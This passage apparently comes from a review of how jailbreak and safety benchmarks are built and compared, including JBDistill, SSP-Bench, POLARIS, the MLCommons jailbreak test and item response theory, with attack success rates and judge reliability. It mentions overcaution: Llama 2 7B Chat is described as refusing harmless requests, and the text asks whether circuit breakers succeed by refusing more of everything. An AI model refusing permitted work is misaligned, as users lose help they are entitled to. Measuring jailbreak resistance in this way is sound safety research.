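None of the ten models was used to select the prompts, but five belong to the Llama or Gemma families or were built on a Llama model. A prompt that jailbreaks Gemma 2 9B might work especially well on Gemma 2 27B, and the benchmark would then make the whole family look less safe than it is.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing one model family from the development models, rebuilding the benchmark of the most successful prompts, and checking how that family's larger or newer members performed on it.

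| Family removed | Model tested | ASR before | ASR after | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8% | 93.6% | 6th, 6th |
| Llama | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 7.0% | 5.6% | 1st, 1st |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B | 90.2% | 88.6% | 5th, 4th |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 96.8% | 8th, 8th |

Zhang and colleagues find no evidence of significant bias. The changes are small, and with 500 prompts each could be due to chance. Yet all four ASRs fell, as one would expect if the original prompts were slightly biased against the family. The drop could also come from using fewer development models. In another experiment, average ASR rose as they added development models, so removing some should lower every model's ASR a little. Comparing the drop for Gemma models with the drop for unrelated models such as GPT-4o would help separate the two explanations, but the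 paper reports only the drop for Gemma models. The test does rule out a large bias, at least for these two families.

On a second panel of 13 models, ten had higher ASRs on the most successful prompts than the development models' average. Normally one would expect the reverse, because the prompts were selected for beating the development models. Zhang and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the four development models, has a fairly low ASR, and they suspect this is because it is very conservative and often refuses harmless requests as well. Its low ASR reduces the average that the other models have to exceed, so the result is weaker evidence of generality than it looks and is little help in estimating how much the selection overstates ASRs on the development models.

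The same part of the paper reports an ASR above 60% for every model tested, including o1. This is true of the 13 models on that panel, which leaves out the model with circuit breakers. That model is on the main panel and failed on only 7% of the same prompts. At least one kind of defence therefore works against most of the benchmark's prompts, which is arguably a strength of the benchmark, because a test that every model fails can't show that a defence works.

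### Does the ranking survive a rebuild?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether JBDistill's rankings depend heavily on which models or prompts went into the benchmark. They built five variants of the benchmark of the most successful prompts and compared each variant's ranking of the ten models with the original ranking.

| Change | Reversed pairs (of 45) | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Double the size to 1,000 prompts | 1 | 0.96 |
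| Remove Gemma from the development models | 2 | 0.91 |
| Remove OLMo | 2 | 0.91 |
| Remove both Llama models | 3 | 0.87 |
| Rebuild without any of the original prompts | 4 | 0.82 |

An average of 2.4 reversed pairs is a good result, especially with so many models close together near 100%. The reversals could all be among the 13 pairs that the original benchmark didn't separate, but this is only a guess because the paper doesn't list the reversed pairs.

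The first four variants may share many prompts with the original, which makes agreement easier. The attacks on Gemma produced 22% of the original prompts, those on OLMo 31%, and those on the two Llama models 48%. The number of reversed pairs rises roughly in line with these shares and is highest in the last variant, where all the prompts are new. Four cases aren't enough to establish a trend, but the last variant is clearly the best guide to what will happen when a new edition replaces the benchmark.

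It is also the most relevant to JBDistill's purpose. The method is meant to be renewable, meaning a builder can rerun it with new attacks and models once the old prompts have leaked into training data or stopped working. The five variants show that the ranking doesn't depend much on the particular prompts, but they all use the same seed goals, judge and selection rule, so they don't show whether the ranking would hold if any of those changed.

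### The judge that selects also scores

The paper names only one judge for single-turn responses, so the same judge presumably both selected the prompts and scored the final results. This could inflate the ASRs of the selected benchmarks more than the ASR of the random one.

Suppose that 5% of the prompts in the pool reliably lead models to give harmless answers that the judge mistakes for harmful ones. In a random draw, these prompts make up about 5% of the benchmark. But most-successful selection ranks them at the top, because they appear to succeed against all four development models. If only 20% of the pool appears to succeed against all four, the misjudged prompts make up a quarter of that group. Testing on other models doesn't solve the problem, because the judge will probably make the same mistake about their answers.

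Nobody knows whether this happened to any great extent. At least one prompt in the paper's appendix asks only for a general overview of its subject, which a developer might be happy for a model to give. The judge compares the response with the seed goal, so it should reject an answer that is too general to achieve the goal, but this is hard to judge.

Zhang and colleagues chose the single-turn judge because earlier work had found that it agreed well with people. They ran it with Llama 3.3 70B rather than Llama 3.1 70B, which is on the panel and might have been biased for or against its own answers. The two models are closely related, though, so this precaution may not be enough.

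The JBDistill paper did test its multi-turn judge on 100 conversations that three experts had also labelled. The experts agreed unanimously on 91 of them, and the judge gave the same verdict on all 91. It agreed with the majority on seven of the other nine, or 98 out of 100 overall. That is much higher agreement than judges achieved in most other studies, but it isn't direct evidence about the single-turn results, and the paper doesn't report agreement by benchmark or selection rule. It would be more useful to have people label perhaps 100 apparent successes from the random benchmark and 100 from the most successful prompts. If the share of real successes were the same in both, most of the 29-point gain would be real.

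### Questions outside the experiment

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge limitations that mostly concern scope. The goals are all in English, the attacks all produce readable text, and the experiment doesn't measure over-refusal. They suggest that a later version could add goals and a judge to measure it. Without that measurement, it isn't clear whether the model with circuit breakers got its 7% by recognising harmful requests or by refusing more of everything. They also say that JBDistill shouldn't replace red-teaming, in which people or programs search for new weaknesses in a particular model.

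Zhang and colleagues compare each rebuilt benchmark's ranking with the original's, but they don't also compare rankings across the different types of benchmark. If HarmBench ranks the ten models in the same order as the most successful attack prompts do, 200 plain requests would be enough for someone who only wants to know which model is safer. If the orders differ, one of the two rankings may be wrong, or resisting plain requests and resisting attacks may be partly different abilities. This gap is easier to fill because they ran every benchmark on the same ten models, so the necessary verdicts must already exist.

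## Comparisons of generated benchmarks with older ones

The JBDistill experiment ran the same panel of models on every benchmark it compared. Other benchmark builders compare their benchmarks with older ones less strictly and use different statistics as evidence.

### AutoBencher: searching for a high ASR

In 2024, Li and colleagues introduced AutoBencher, a program that searches for the harmful topics with the highest average attack success rate (ASR), using the results of each round to guide the next. They report that the resulting safety dataset has an ASR 20% higher than older ones such as HarmBench and XSTest.

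This result shows that the search works. It is weaker evidence that the dataset is better, because HarmBench chose requests for their harmfulness rather than searching for those that models fail most often. Li and colleagues also count every response that isn't a refusal as a success. Deniz and colleagues criticise AutoBencher for writing its harmful requests without an outside source, which leaves a model to judge its own labels. XSTest is also an odd comparison, because it tests for over-refusal.

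### SSP-Bench: selecting prompts that divide models

Deniz and colleagues use a more elaborate selection process for SSP-Bench and publish enough of their results for others to check it. They select the safety prompts in three stages.

1. A language model writes the requests in eight rounds. If the three small models on the steering panel answer safely too often, the next round asks for harder requests, and if they fail too often, it asks for easier ones. This produced a pool of 4,656 requests that passed the checks.
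2. A second panel, made up of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of various sizes, answers every request in the pool. If a share $p$ of these models answers safely, the request has a difficulty of $1-p$ and a separability of $p(1-p)$.
3. A program adds requests to the benchmark one at a time. It always takes the request with the highest weighted sum of difficulty, separability, novelty (distance from the older prompts) and diversity, provided the request isn't too similar to one already chosen. Separability has the largest weight.

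The final benchmark has 1,768 prompts, or 38% of the pool. Separability here describes a single prompt, unlike the share of separated model pairs. It is 0.25 if half the models fail the prompt, 0.09 if one in ten fails, and 0 if all or none fail. It depends only on the share of models that fail, so a prompt that only the safest half fails scores as high as one that only the least safe half fails.

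Deniz and colleagues then tested 24 other models. The models' safety scores (the share of prompts a model answers safely) ranged from 51.7% for Llama 3.3 70B to 99.4% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a spread of 47.7 points. The same models' scores on the older collection, aiXamine, spanned only 14.1 points.

Part of this difference may arise because aiXamine averages seven refusal tests with two tests for harmful language. The Qwen 3.5 models answer 98–99% of the SSP-Bench prompts safely but score only about 42% on one of the harmful-language tests. Averaging such opposite results moves a model's score towards the middle, so the range of scores on the seven refusal tests alone would be a fairer comparison.

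### Is a 1-point difference more than noise?

Deniz and colleagues also report a "discrimination" of 94.2% for safety, meaning the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 1 point. This figure and the range of 47.7 points seem to come from different sets of scores. The 94.2% matches a table of 20 models in which Gemma 3 27B has a safety score of 13.5%, whereas the main ranking gives it 85.5%. Among the 24 scores in the main ranking, 250 of the 276 pairs (90.6%) differ by more than 1 point.

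With 1,768 independent prompts, two models scoring near 99% must differ by about 0.7 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The required gap is about 2 points near 90%, 3 near 70%, and 3.3 near 50%, so a 1-point difference is not significant over most of the range.

This has little effect on the total. Among the 24 published scores, eight pairs are more than 1 point apart but fail the direct test, while about five pairs are less than 1 point apart but pass it because their scores are near 100%. The direct test therefore distinguishes about 247 pairs instead of 250. The high discrimination is mostly real, at least if the prompts are independent, but a 1-point gap doesn't reliably establish the order of two particular models. The prompts may not be fully independent, since 938 of the 1,768 are mutated versions of requests, and several may share a goal.

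### The combined score

The third statistic, stability, is the average share of model pairs that are in the same order on two versions of the benchmark. Deniz and colleagues ran the whole process three times, ranked the models on each version, and calculated stability as $(1+\tau)/2$, where $\tau$ is the average Kendall's $\tau$ between the rankings. The safety benchmark's stability is 0.966, so on average 3.4% of pairs swap places between versions.

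A random ranking has a stability of about 0.5, because any two models have an even chance of keeping their order. The value is 0 only if the second ranking is the exact reverse of the first. The worst stability a benchmark is likely to have is therefore about 0.5.

To get one score for quality, Deniz and colleagues take the harmonic mean of stability and discrimination:

$$Q=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Stab}\cdot\mathrm{Disc}}{\mathrm{Stab}+\mathrm{Disc}}$$

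For safety, $Q$ is 0.954. $Q$ is a harmonic mean rather than an arithmetic one because it should be near zero if either property fails. This is true of discrimination but not of stability. For example, a benchmark with a discrimination of 0.942 that ranked models at random in every version would still have a $Q$ of 0.65. Using $\tau$ itself, with negative values set to zero, would fix this.

Deniz and colleagues also measured what the selection adds by drawing 20 random subsets of the same size from the pool and trying other selection rules.

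| Safety prompts chosen by | Stability | Discrimination | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.945 | 0.852 | 0.896 |
| Difficulty only | 0.963 | 0.932 | 0.947 |
| Three objectives with equal weights | 0.949 | 0.905 | 0.927 |
| Published rule | 0.966 | 0.942 | 0.954 |

Selection raises discrimination by 9 points and stability by 2 compared with a random draw. The random draw already achieves most of the discrimination, so the pool contains many prompts on which models differ. Choosing the most difficult prompts works almost as well as using the full formula. This is expected when most models are fairly safe, because harder prompts lower scores that would otherwise be near 100% and leave more room for differences.

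### POLARIS: tests from written policies

*S-Eval*, another generated benchmark from 2024, starts from material by experts. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, object that such methods can't show which rules of a policy they have tested. Their system, POLARIS, starts from the rules. They used a language model to split 16 usage policies from nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents into single rules, and to translate each into logic. For example, "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" becomes two rules.

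The people and objects in the rules become points in a network, and the actions become links between them. A language model adds more links, such as one between a chemistry laboratory and the chemicals found there. The program then takes random walks through the network, and another model turns each path into a request with a plausible, innocent-sounding context. Every request can therefore be traced to a rule.

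Lu and colleagues measure coverage by distance, with an older benchmark $B$ serving as the list. A prompt in $B$ counts as covered if the generated set $G$ contains a prompt within a cosine distance $\delta$ of it:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\delta(G\to B)=\sum_{b\in B}w_b\,\mathbf{1}\Big[\min_{g\in G}d(b,g)\le\delta\Big],\qquad w_b=\frac{d_{15}(b)}{\sum_{b'\in B}d_{15}(b')}$$

Here $d_{15}(b)$ is the distance from $b$ to its 15th-nearest neighbour in $B$. The weights stop a cluster of near-copies from dominating the score. If 90 similar prompts each have a $d_{15}$ of 0.1 and ten isolated ones each have a $d_{15}$ of 0.6, the isolated prompts make up 40% of the total weight instead of 10%. Novelty is the weighted share of generated prompts that the older benchmark does not cover, or $1-\mathrm{Cov}_\delta(B\to G)$.

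The table gives coverage in both directions for HarmBench and for AIR-Bench, an older benchmark based on regulations and company policies.

| Distance $\delta$ | HarmBench covered by POLARIS | POLARIS covered by HarmBench | AIR-Bench covered by POLARIS | POLARIS covered by AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45.2% | 4.0% | 29.2% | 19.3% |
| 0.5 | 73.9% | 21.6% | 68.4% | 64.7% |
| 0.6 | 93.2% | 64.7% | 94.8% | 93.8% |

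Lu and colleagues emphasise the results at a distance threshold of 0.6, where POLARIS covers over 90% of most older benchmarks. But at that threshold, AIR-Bench covers almost as much of POLARIS as POLARIS covers of AIR-Bench. At 0.4, neither covers even a third of the other. Choosing between these thresholds would require knowing how far apart two prompts can be and still be requests for the same harm. People could judge this on a sample of pairs.

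Coverage also depends on the sizes of the two sets. Adding prompts to the generated set cannot lower its coverage of the older benchmark, because each older prompt's nearest neighbour either stays the same or is replaced by a closer one. A small older benchmark will also leave much of a large generated set uncovered, which makes the generated set look novel. Comparing sets of equal size would remove both advantages.

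Coverage and novelty also let a builder present opposite results as improvements. When Lu and colleagues replaced the model that writes the requests with a larger one, coverage of HarmBench at 0.4 fell from 45.2% to 18.0%, and novelty rose from 96.0% to 98.8%. They interpret this as greater creativity, which it may be, but the same change would occur if the prompts became less related to harmful subjects.

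Another measure of coverage is the share of policy rules with at least one matching prompt. POLARIS covers 100% of the rules in every policy, as expected, because it generates its prompts from those rules. HarmBench covers 77% to 100% of the rules, depending on the policy, and AIR-Bench covers 88% to 100%.

### Counting successes instead of measuring a rate

Finally, the POLARIS paper compares benchmarks by the number of successful attacks on six models, all from 2023 or 2024, according to each of five judges. POLARIS has the highest count in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and judge. On Mistral 7B, for instance, with GPT-5 mini as the judge, POLARIS has 13,722 successes, AIR-Bench has 2,850 and HarmBench has 157.

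HarmBench could not have had more successes than POLARIS in this comparison because it has only 510 goals. One judge counted 14,743 successes for POLARIS on Mistral, so the POLARIS set must contain at least that many prompts. If Lu and colleagues used the batch of 28,660 prompts whose cost they report, the successes GPT-5 mini counted on Llama 2 amount to an ASR of about 3% for POLARIS, compared with at least 4% for HarmBench.

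Lu and colleagues defend counting successful prompts by analogy with fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of easily produced inputs to find as many faults as possible. POLARIS produces 1,000 prompts for about $2.47. Finding many failures at low cost is useful to a developer if the failures are different. But the 13,722 successful prompts can't be counted as separate weaknesses, because many may concern the same rule. Since Lu and colleagues know which rule each prompt comes from, they could instead count the rules that each model fails to follow, which would be a form of versatility.

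Some responses counted as successes may not be safety failures. Lu and colleagues estimate that 92.9% of the generated requests target something the policies forbid. If the same share holds for the batch of 28,660, about 2,000 requests do not. One of their examples is a question about how an employee can download a salary report when his VPN, the secure connection to his office, is down. A model that answers it may be giving legitimate help.

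The fairest comparison is with an automated red-teaming method that rewards a model for finding unfamiliar attacks, because Lu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of queries. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, POLARIS had more successes on all six models, from about 5 times as many on Qwen 7B to more than 300 times as many on Vicuna.

### MLCommons: tuning the attacks on 15 prompts

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe a test of resistance to jailbreaks that accompanies AILuminate, a general safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. They justify the test by its documented procedures and a baseline that follows an established safety standard, rather than by a higher ASR than other benchmarks have. They gave eight open models 264 plain requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, then repeated the test with the requests rewritten by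 jailbreak attacks. The average unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points called the Resilience Gap.

Selection affects both of these rates. Maple and colleagues tested about 12,000 plain requests on 12 models and kept those that at least two models answered unsafely. They then favored requests that most models answered safely, and two reviewers made the final choice. A request that barely passed the filter was answered unsafely by 2 of the 12 models, or 17%. The baseline of 11.08% therefore depends partly on the filter and does not estimate how often models answer a typical request unsafely.

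Most attacks have several options, such as which template to use. Maple and colleagues tried various configurations of each attack on about 15 development prompts and three models, which gave about 45 responses per configuration, and kept the ones with the highest ASR. If an attack had ten configurations that all truly succeeded 30% of the time, the best of the ten would typically show about 40% by luck, given 45 independent responses each.

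This luck doesn't inflate the final results, because the development prompts are not among the 264, but it means the chosen configuration may not be the best one. An attack with many options is also more likely to include an effective one than an attack with two, which could contribute to the differences between types of attack. The unsafe rate is highest for role-play and templates, at 35.7%, and lowest for encodings and small changes to the text, at between 12.0% and 14.9%.

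A more serious problem is that Qwen 2.5 7B is both one of the three development models and one of the eight tested systems. One attack also used it to write prompts. Maple and colleagues disclose the overlap and calculate that removing that attack would lower Qwen's unsafe rate under attack, $R$, by at most $(1-R)/10$, or 5 points if $R$ is 50%, and wouldn't change its grade. But the calculation covers only that attack, and Qwen's responses helped determine the configurations of all of them. The other two development models have newer relatives among the tested systems, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This doesn't seem to have raised the relatives' unsafe rates much, since both had lower rates under attack than without it.

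### Grades relative to a reference system

Maple and colleagues give each system a grade by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference system. A system is "very good" if the ratio is at most 0.5, "good" if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, "fair" from 1.5 up to 3, and "poor" from 3 upwards. ("Excellent" requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%, whatever the reference does.)

Relative grades partly solve the problem of tuning for a high ASR. Suppose the reference has an unsafe rate of 20% and four other systems have rates of 8%, 25%, 40% and 60%, which give them grades of very good, good, fair and poor. If better-tuned attacks doubled the rates of the reference and the first three systems, those systems' ratios and grades would stay the same. But the fourth system's rate can't exceed 100%, and with the reference at 40%, even a system that failed every time would have a ratio of only 2.5 and a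 grade of fair. The grades therefore stop distinguishing the worst systems when attacks are very effective.

The choice of reference system also affects the comparison. The reference is the second-best of the three smaller systems on the plain requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B is one of those three. If the tuning makes the reference's rate under attack too high, every other system looks better than it should.

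The judge's error rates don't help correct these results. On 859 human-labelled responses, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark's responses, but under attack it flagged only 18.65%. The formula for correcting a judge's errors would therefore give a negative unsafe rate, and the labelled responses must have been harder to judge than those in the benchmark.

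### Winning on the statistic used for selection

The table compares what builders used to make their benchmarks with what they offer as evidence of quality.

| Benchmark | Used to generate or select prompts | Offered as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AutoBencher (safety) | Average ASR | Average ASR |
| SSP-Bench | Difficulty, separability, novelty, diversity | Range, discrimination, stability |
| POLARIS | Policy rules, contexts that lower refusal | Rules covered, distance-based coverage, novelty, successful attacks |
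| MLCommons | Unsafe answers to plain requests, ASR of attack configurations | Documented procedure, established safety standard |

In the first three rows, at least one statistic appears in both columns in some form. To see why this is a problem, suppose two builders have equally good pools of 1,000 prompts each. One draws 100 prompts at random, and the other takes the 100 on which models differ most. The second builder's benchmark will have higher discrimination, even on new models, although the pool it came from was no better.

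The result is still useful to someone choosing between the two finished benchmarks, but it doesn't support a claim that the second builder's way of writing prompts is better. Testing that would require applying the same selection to both pools. Deniz and colleagues compare their selected prompts with random draws from their own pool, which isolates the effect of selection, but they don't compare them with a selected set of older prompts. Even if models answer 98% of an old collection safely on average, it may contain a few hundred prompts that separate the models well. If models' scores on those prompts had a range of 40 points, a company could get most of SSP-Bench's discrimination without generating new prompts, though the old prompts would still be public and might be in training data.

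### Do the usual replies solve this?

Deniz and colleagues test their prompts on held-out models. This reduces the effect of luck in selection, because a prompt that divided the selection panel by chance is unlikely to divide a new panel. It doesn't remove bias for or against certain model families. Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters were used to select the prompts, and Llama 3.3 70B then came last. Yet Qwen 2.5 models were also used, and the Qwen 3.5 models came near the top. Selecting prompts without the Llama models and repeating the test would show whether their use in selection contributed to Llama 3.3's low score.

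Deniz and colleagues repeated the process with a different steering panel, and the two rankings had a $\tau$ of 0.93. But they used the same panel to select the final prompts. The new steering panel also consisted of three models that they later ranked, and both steering panels had answered 1,626 of the same prompts, so the two benchmarks may overlap a good deal.

Regenerating the benchmark is a better check against chance. SSP-Bench's three safety versions have different prompts, with a mean cosine distance of 0.41 from each prompt to its nearest neighbour in another version, so the ranking doesn't depend on particular wordings. But all three versions use the same incident database, selection panel, selection rule and judge, so a bias in any of these would appear in every version.

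A third reply is to use several judges. LlamaGuard 4 ranks 20 models on SSP-Bench in nearly the same order as the main judge ($\tau$ = 0.865). The main judge is related to the top-ranked model, gpt-oss-120b, but LlamaGuard 4 also ranks that model near the top, so bias toward a related model doesn't explain its position. Deniz and colleagues conclude from this that the rankings don't depend on the judge.

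The benchmark's measured discrimination depends on the judge. The average safety score is 75.1% with the main judge and 96.0% with LlamaGuard 4. Switching to LlamaGuard 4 also shrinks the range of the 20 scores from 86 points to 25 and lowers the share of pairs more than 1 point apart from 94.2% to 76.3%. Deniz and colleagues explain that LlamaGuard 4 is more permissive and has no category for some of the harms in the benchmark, such as manipulation, so its lower discrimination figures aren't necessarily the right ones. But anyone claiming that one benchmark discriminates better than another should state which judge the result depends on.

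The five judges in the POLARIS comparison disagree far more. For the rival red-teaming method's attacks on Llama 2, four judges count between 16 and 25 successes, while HarmBench's judge counts 11,055. Some figures are probably mistakes or missing data. On Mistral, GPT-4.1 counts no successes for SOS-Bench, a set of requests about science, while the other four judges count between 1,368 and 2,367. On Llama 2, POLARIS comes first only when GPT-4.1 is the judge, and GPT-4.1 also counts no successes for AIR-Bench or SOS-Bench on that model. Using five judges makes such problems visible, but someone still has to read a sample of the responses to find out which judge is right.

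One way to defend a new benchmark is to show that its ranking of models agrees with older rankings. The comparison is difficult to interpret, because perfect agreement would suggest that the new benchmark adds little, and disagreement might mean that either one is wrong. SSP-Bench's ranking has a rank correlation ($\tau$) of −0.016 with aiXamine's overall safety ranking, but 0.67 with the average of aiXamine's seven refusal tests. The higher correlation is good evidence that SSP-Bench measures refusal of harmful requests, as intended.

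The first figure depends heavily on which models are included. On the 24 scores in the main ranking, $\tau$ is about −0.10. Five of those scores belong to Qwen 3.5 models, which have the five lowest scores on aiXamine and some of the highest on SSP-Bench. Without them, $\tau$ rises to about 0.26. On ten non-Qwen models that also appear in HELM Safety, another public ranking, SSP-Bench's $\tau$ is 0.47 with aiXamine and 0.60 with HELM. The older rankings may be misleading, but much of the apparent loss of agreement comes from including five models from the same family.

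### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair comparison would test models that neither benchmark's builder used to write, steer, tune or select prompts, preferably only one or two from each family. Every model would answer the same number of prompts from each benchmark, with the same number of prompts per goal and the same number of tries. The tester would apply the same selection rule to both prompt pools if the claim is about the finished benchmarks, or draw at random from both if it is about the methods of writing prompts.

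A fair comparison would use the same judge to score all the responses, and people would check a sample from each benchmark separately in case the judge's errors favour one of them. The list of categories used to measure coverage should come from someone other than the benchmark's builder, because a builder who generates prompts from a list will always cover that list.

The tester should also choose the statistic in advance and define it the same way for both benchmarks. SSP-Bench's discrimination of 94.2% and JBDistill's separability of 84.4% aren't directly comparable, because the first uses a fixed margin of 1 point and the second requires that confidence intervals don't overlap. The panels, judges and numbers of prompts also differ. Maple and colleagues rightly decline to treat the fall in the Resilience Gap, from 19.8 points in their earlier release to 7.57, as evidence that models have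 become safer, because they changed the models, requests, attacks and judge between releases. Running both versions on the same eight systems with the same judge would show how much of the fall comes from the benchmark itself.

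## Which prompts tell models apart: evidence from item response theory

The statistics described so far treat a benchmark's prompts as interchangeable. A failure on any prompt adds the same amount to an ASR, and separability depends only on the ASRs and their error margins. But a prompt doesn't help a tester tell models apart if every model refuses it or every model answers it. Two groups of researchers have recently used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to find out which prompts in safety benchmarks produce the ranking of models and how few would be enough to reproduce it.

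### The two-parameter model

Item response theory (IRT) starts from a table of students' right and wrong answers and estimates two things together: how able each student is and how hard each question is. In the safety version, the models are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability that model $m$ responds safely to prompt $j$ is

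$$P_{mj}=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m-b_j)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The model's ability $\theta_m$ is how safe it is on this benchmark. The prompt's difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a model responds safely half the time. The prompt's discrimination $a_j$ controls how sharply the probability of a safe response rises around that point.

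On a prompt with $b=0$ and $a=2$, a model with an ability of 1 responds safely 88% of the time, and a model with an ability of −1 does so 12% of the time. If $a$ is only 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a single response is much weaker evidence of which model is safer.

The information that a prompt provides about a model is

$$I_j(\theta)=a_j^2\,P(1-P)$$

With $a=2$, the information is 1.0 when the model has an even chance of responding safely, but only 0.19 when the chance is 95%, because a safe response was almost certain. Discrimination matters even more because the formula squares it, so it takes 16 prompts with $a=0.5$ to get as much information as one with $a=2$.

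Information adds up over prompts, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total. Both groups also assume in advance that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This assumption, called a prior, counts as one extra unit of information:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sum_j I_j(\theta)}}$$

Discrimination reflects which models fail a prompt as well as how many, unlike the $p(1-p)$ that SSP-Bench uses to select prompts. It is high only if the models that fail the prompt also tend to fail the others. Both groups allow only positive values of $a$, so a prompt that mainly the safest models fail would get a value near zero. A builder should probably read such prompts, since errors by the judge could produce the same pattern.

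### Most prompts contribute little

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted this model to six benchmarks. For four of them, they used responses that two language models had rated for the public HELM Safety ranking (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024, *HELM Safety*), and counted a response as safe only if it got the highest rating. For the other two, which are multiple-choice tests, they ran 29 language models themselves.

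The coefficient of variation of the $a$ values, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean, measures how unevenly discrimination is distributed across prompts. It would be 0 if all prompts discriminated equally well.

| Benchmark | Models | Prompts | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 0.97 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 0.93 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 0.92 |
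| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 0.46 |

In the three benchmarks at the top, most prompts discriminate weakly and a few discriminate very well. Some of this unevenness may be noise, because errors in estimating $a$ also spread out the values. The two highest ratios come from the two smallest panels. AIR-Bench has the largest panel, so its ratio is better evidence.

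### Does fitted ability separate models at the ceiling?

The Anthropic Red Team benchmark, which uses prompts from conversations where people tried to make a model misbehave, is close to saturation. Of the 77 models, 67 responded safely to more than 95% of the prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team*, a page on a later release of the HELM results with 81 models, marks the benchmark as saturated. On HarmBench, 19 of the 77 models scored between 95% and 100%. No model scored above 95% on AIR-Bench, SafetyBench or WMDP.

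Spagliardi and colleagues argue that IRT can still tell the saturated models apart. The 67 models range in ability from 1.19 to 6.06, and scores as similar as 0.957 and 0.999 can correspond to abilities almost five units apart.

On 1,000 prompts, those scores correspond to 43 failures and 1 failure. The 4.2-point difference has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so we can tell without an ability estimate that it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

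The ability scale mainly stretches differences near the top of the score range. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have the same difficulty and $a=1$. Ignoring the prior, a model's ability is then its log-odds of a safe response, adjusted for difficulty, and the two models are 3.8 units apart. The same 4.2-point difference between scores of 50% and 54.2% would be only 0.17 units. These units, which Spagliardi and colleagues call "standard", are not standard deviations of this panel. Under the assumed bell curve, about 12% of models would have an ability above 1.19, but at least 87% of the models in this panel do.

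The standard error also grows near the ceiling, where the total information is roughly $a^2$ times the expected number of failures. In the simplified case, the standard error is 0.15 for a model that fails 43 prompts in 1,000 and 0.71 for a model that fails one. The gap of 3.8 units is large enough to distinguish from chance despite this error, but many smaller gaps are not. A model with four failures would be 1.4 units below a model with one, and that difference could easily be chance. To detect a difference, an exact paired test would need seven or eight failures against one, depending on whether the two models fail the same prompt, which corresponds to a gap of about two units.

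Judging errors can also change ability estimates a lot here. If the judge wrongly flagged one in every 200 safe responses, a model with one real failure would appear to have about six, and its estimated ability would drop by 1.8 units. A model with no failures would have an infinite ability estimate without the prior, so the prior largely determines its estimate.

Unlike the score, IRT takes into account which prompts each model failed. If two models have five failures each, the one that failed the more discriminating prompts gets the lower ability. This could help rank models at the ceiling, but only if the $a$ values are right, and on a saturated benchmark many of them must depend on a handful of unsafe responses. In practice, ranking by ability hardly differs from ranking by score, since the rank correlation between them is at least 0.97 on every benchmark. The evidence supports separating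 the top of the 67 models from the bottom, but not a precise order among those with only a few failures.

### Six prompts instead of 5,694

If a few prompts provide most of the information, a tester could use only those. Spagliardi and colleagues adapted a procedure that *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applied to capability tests. The procedure starts with an ability estimate of 0 for a new model and selects the prompt that provides the most information at that ability. After each response, it updates the estimate and selects the next prompt. A model that responds safely tends to get harder prompts, so each model takes a different short test.

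To check the procedure, they set aside ten models at random, estimated $a$ and $b$ for every prompt from the remaining models, and ranked the ten using short tests. They repeated this 70 to 100 times and averaged the Spearman correlation between the short-test and full-benchmark rankings. The table gives the smallest number of prompts they tried at which the adaptive test's average correlation reached 0.90, except for SafetyBench, where it never did.

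| Benchmark | Prompts used | Adaptive test | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | about 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The formula makes it less surprising that six prompts can replace 5,694. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 1, six prompts with $a=2$, each perfectly matched to the model, provide 6 units of information, for a standard error of 0.38. The estimates should then correlate with the true abilities at about 0.93. The result therefore requires a few highly discriminating prompts and models that differ a good deal in ability, and AIR-Bench seems to have both.

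A correlation of 0.91 also leaves room for many small ranking errors. If a short test swapped the first and second of ten models, the third and fourth, and so on, every model would be in the wrong place, yet the correlation would still be 0.94. Six prompts are enough for a rough ordering but not for choosing between two similar models. The adaptive test's advantage over random prompts shrinks quickly as prompts are added, because a larger random draw is likely to include some of the best prompts. With 38 prompts from AIR-Bench, the adaptive test reaches 0.94 and random prompts reach 0.93.

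The claimed 99.9% saving applies only to models tested after the $a$ and $b$ values are known. Estimating those values from 72 models takes about 410,000 responses. HELM had already published these responses, but the builder of a new benchmark would have to collect their own. Spagliardi and colleagues therefore recommend the method for benchmarks that testers will reuse many times.

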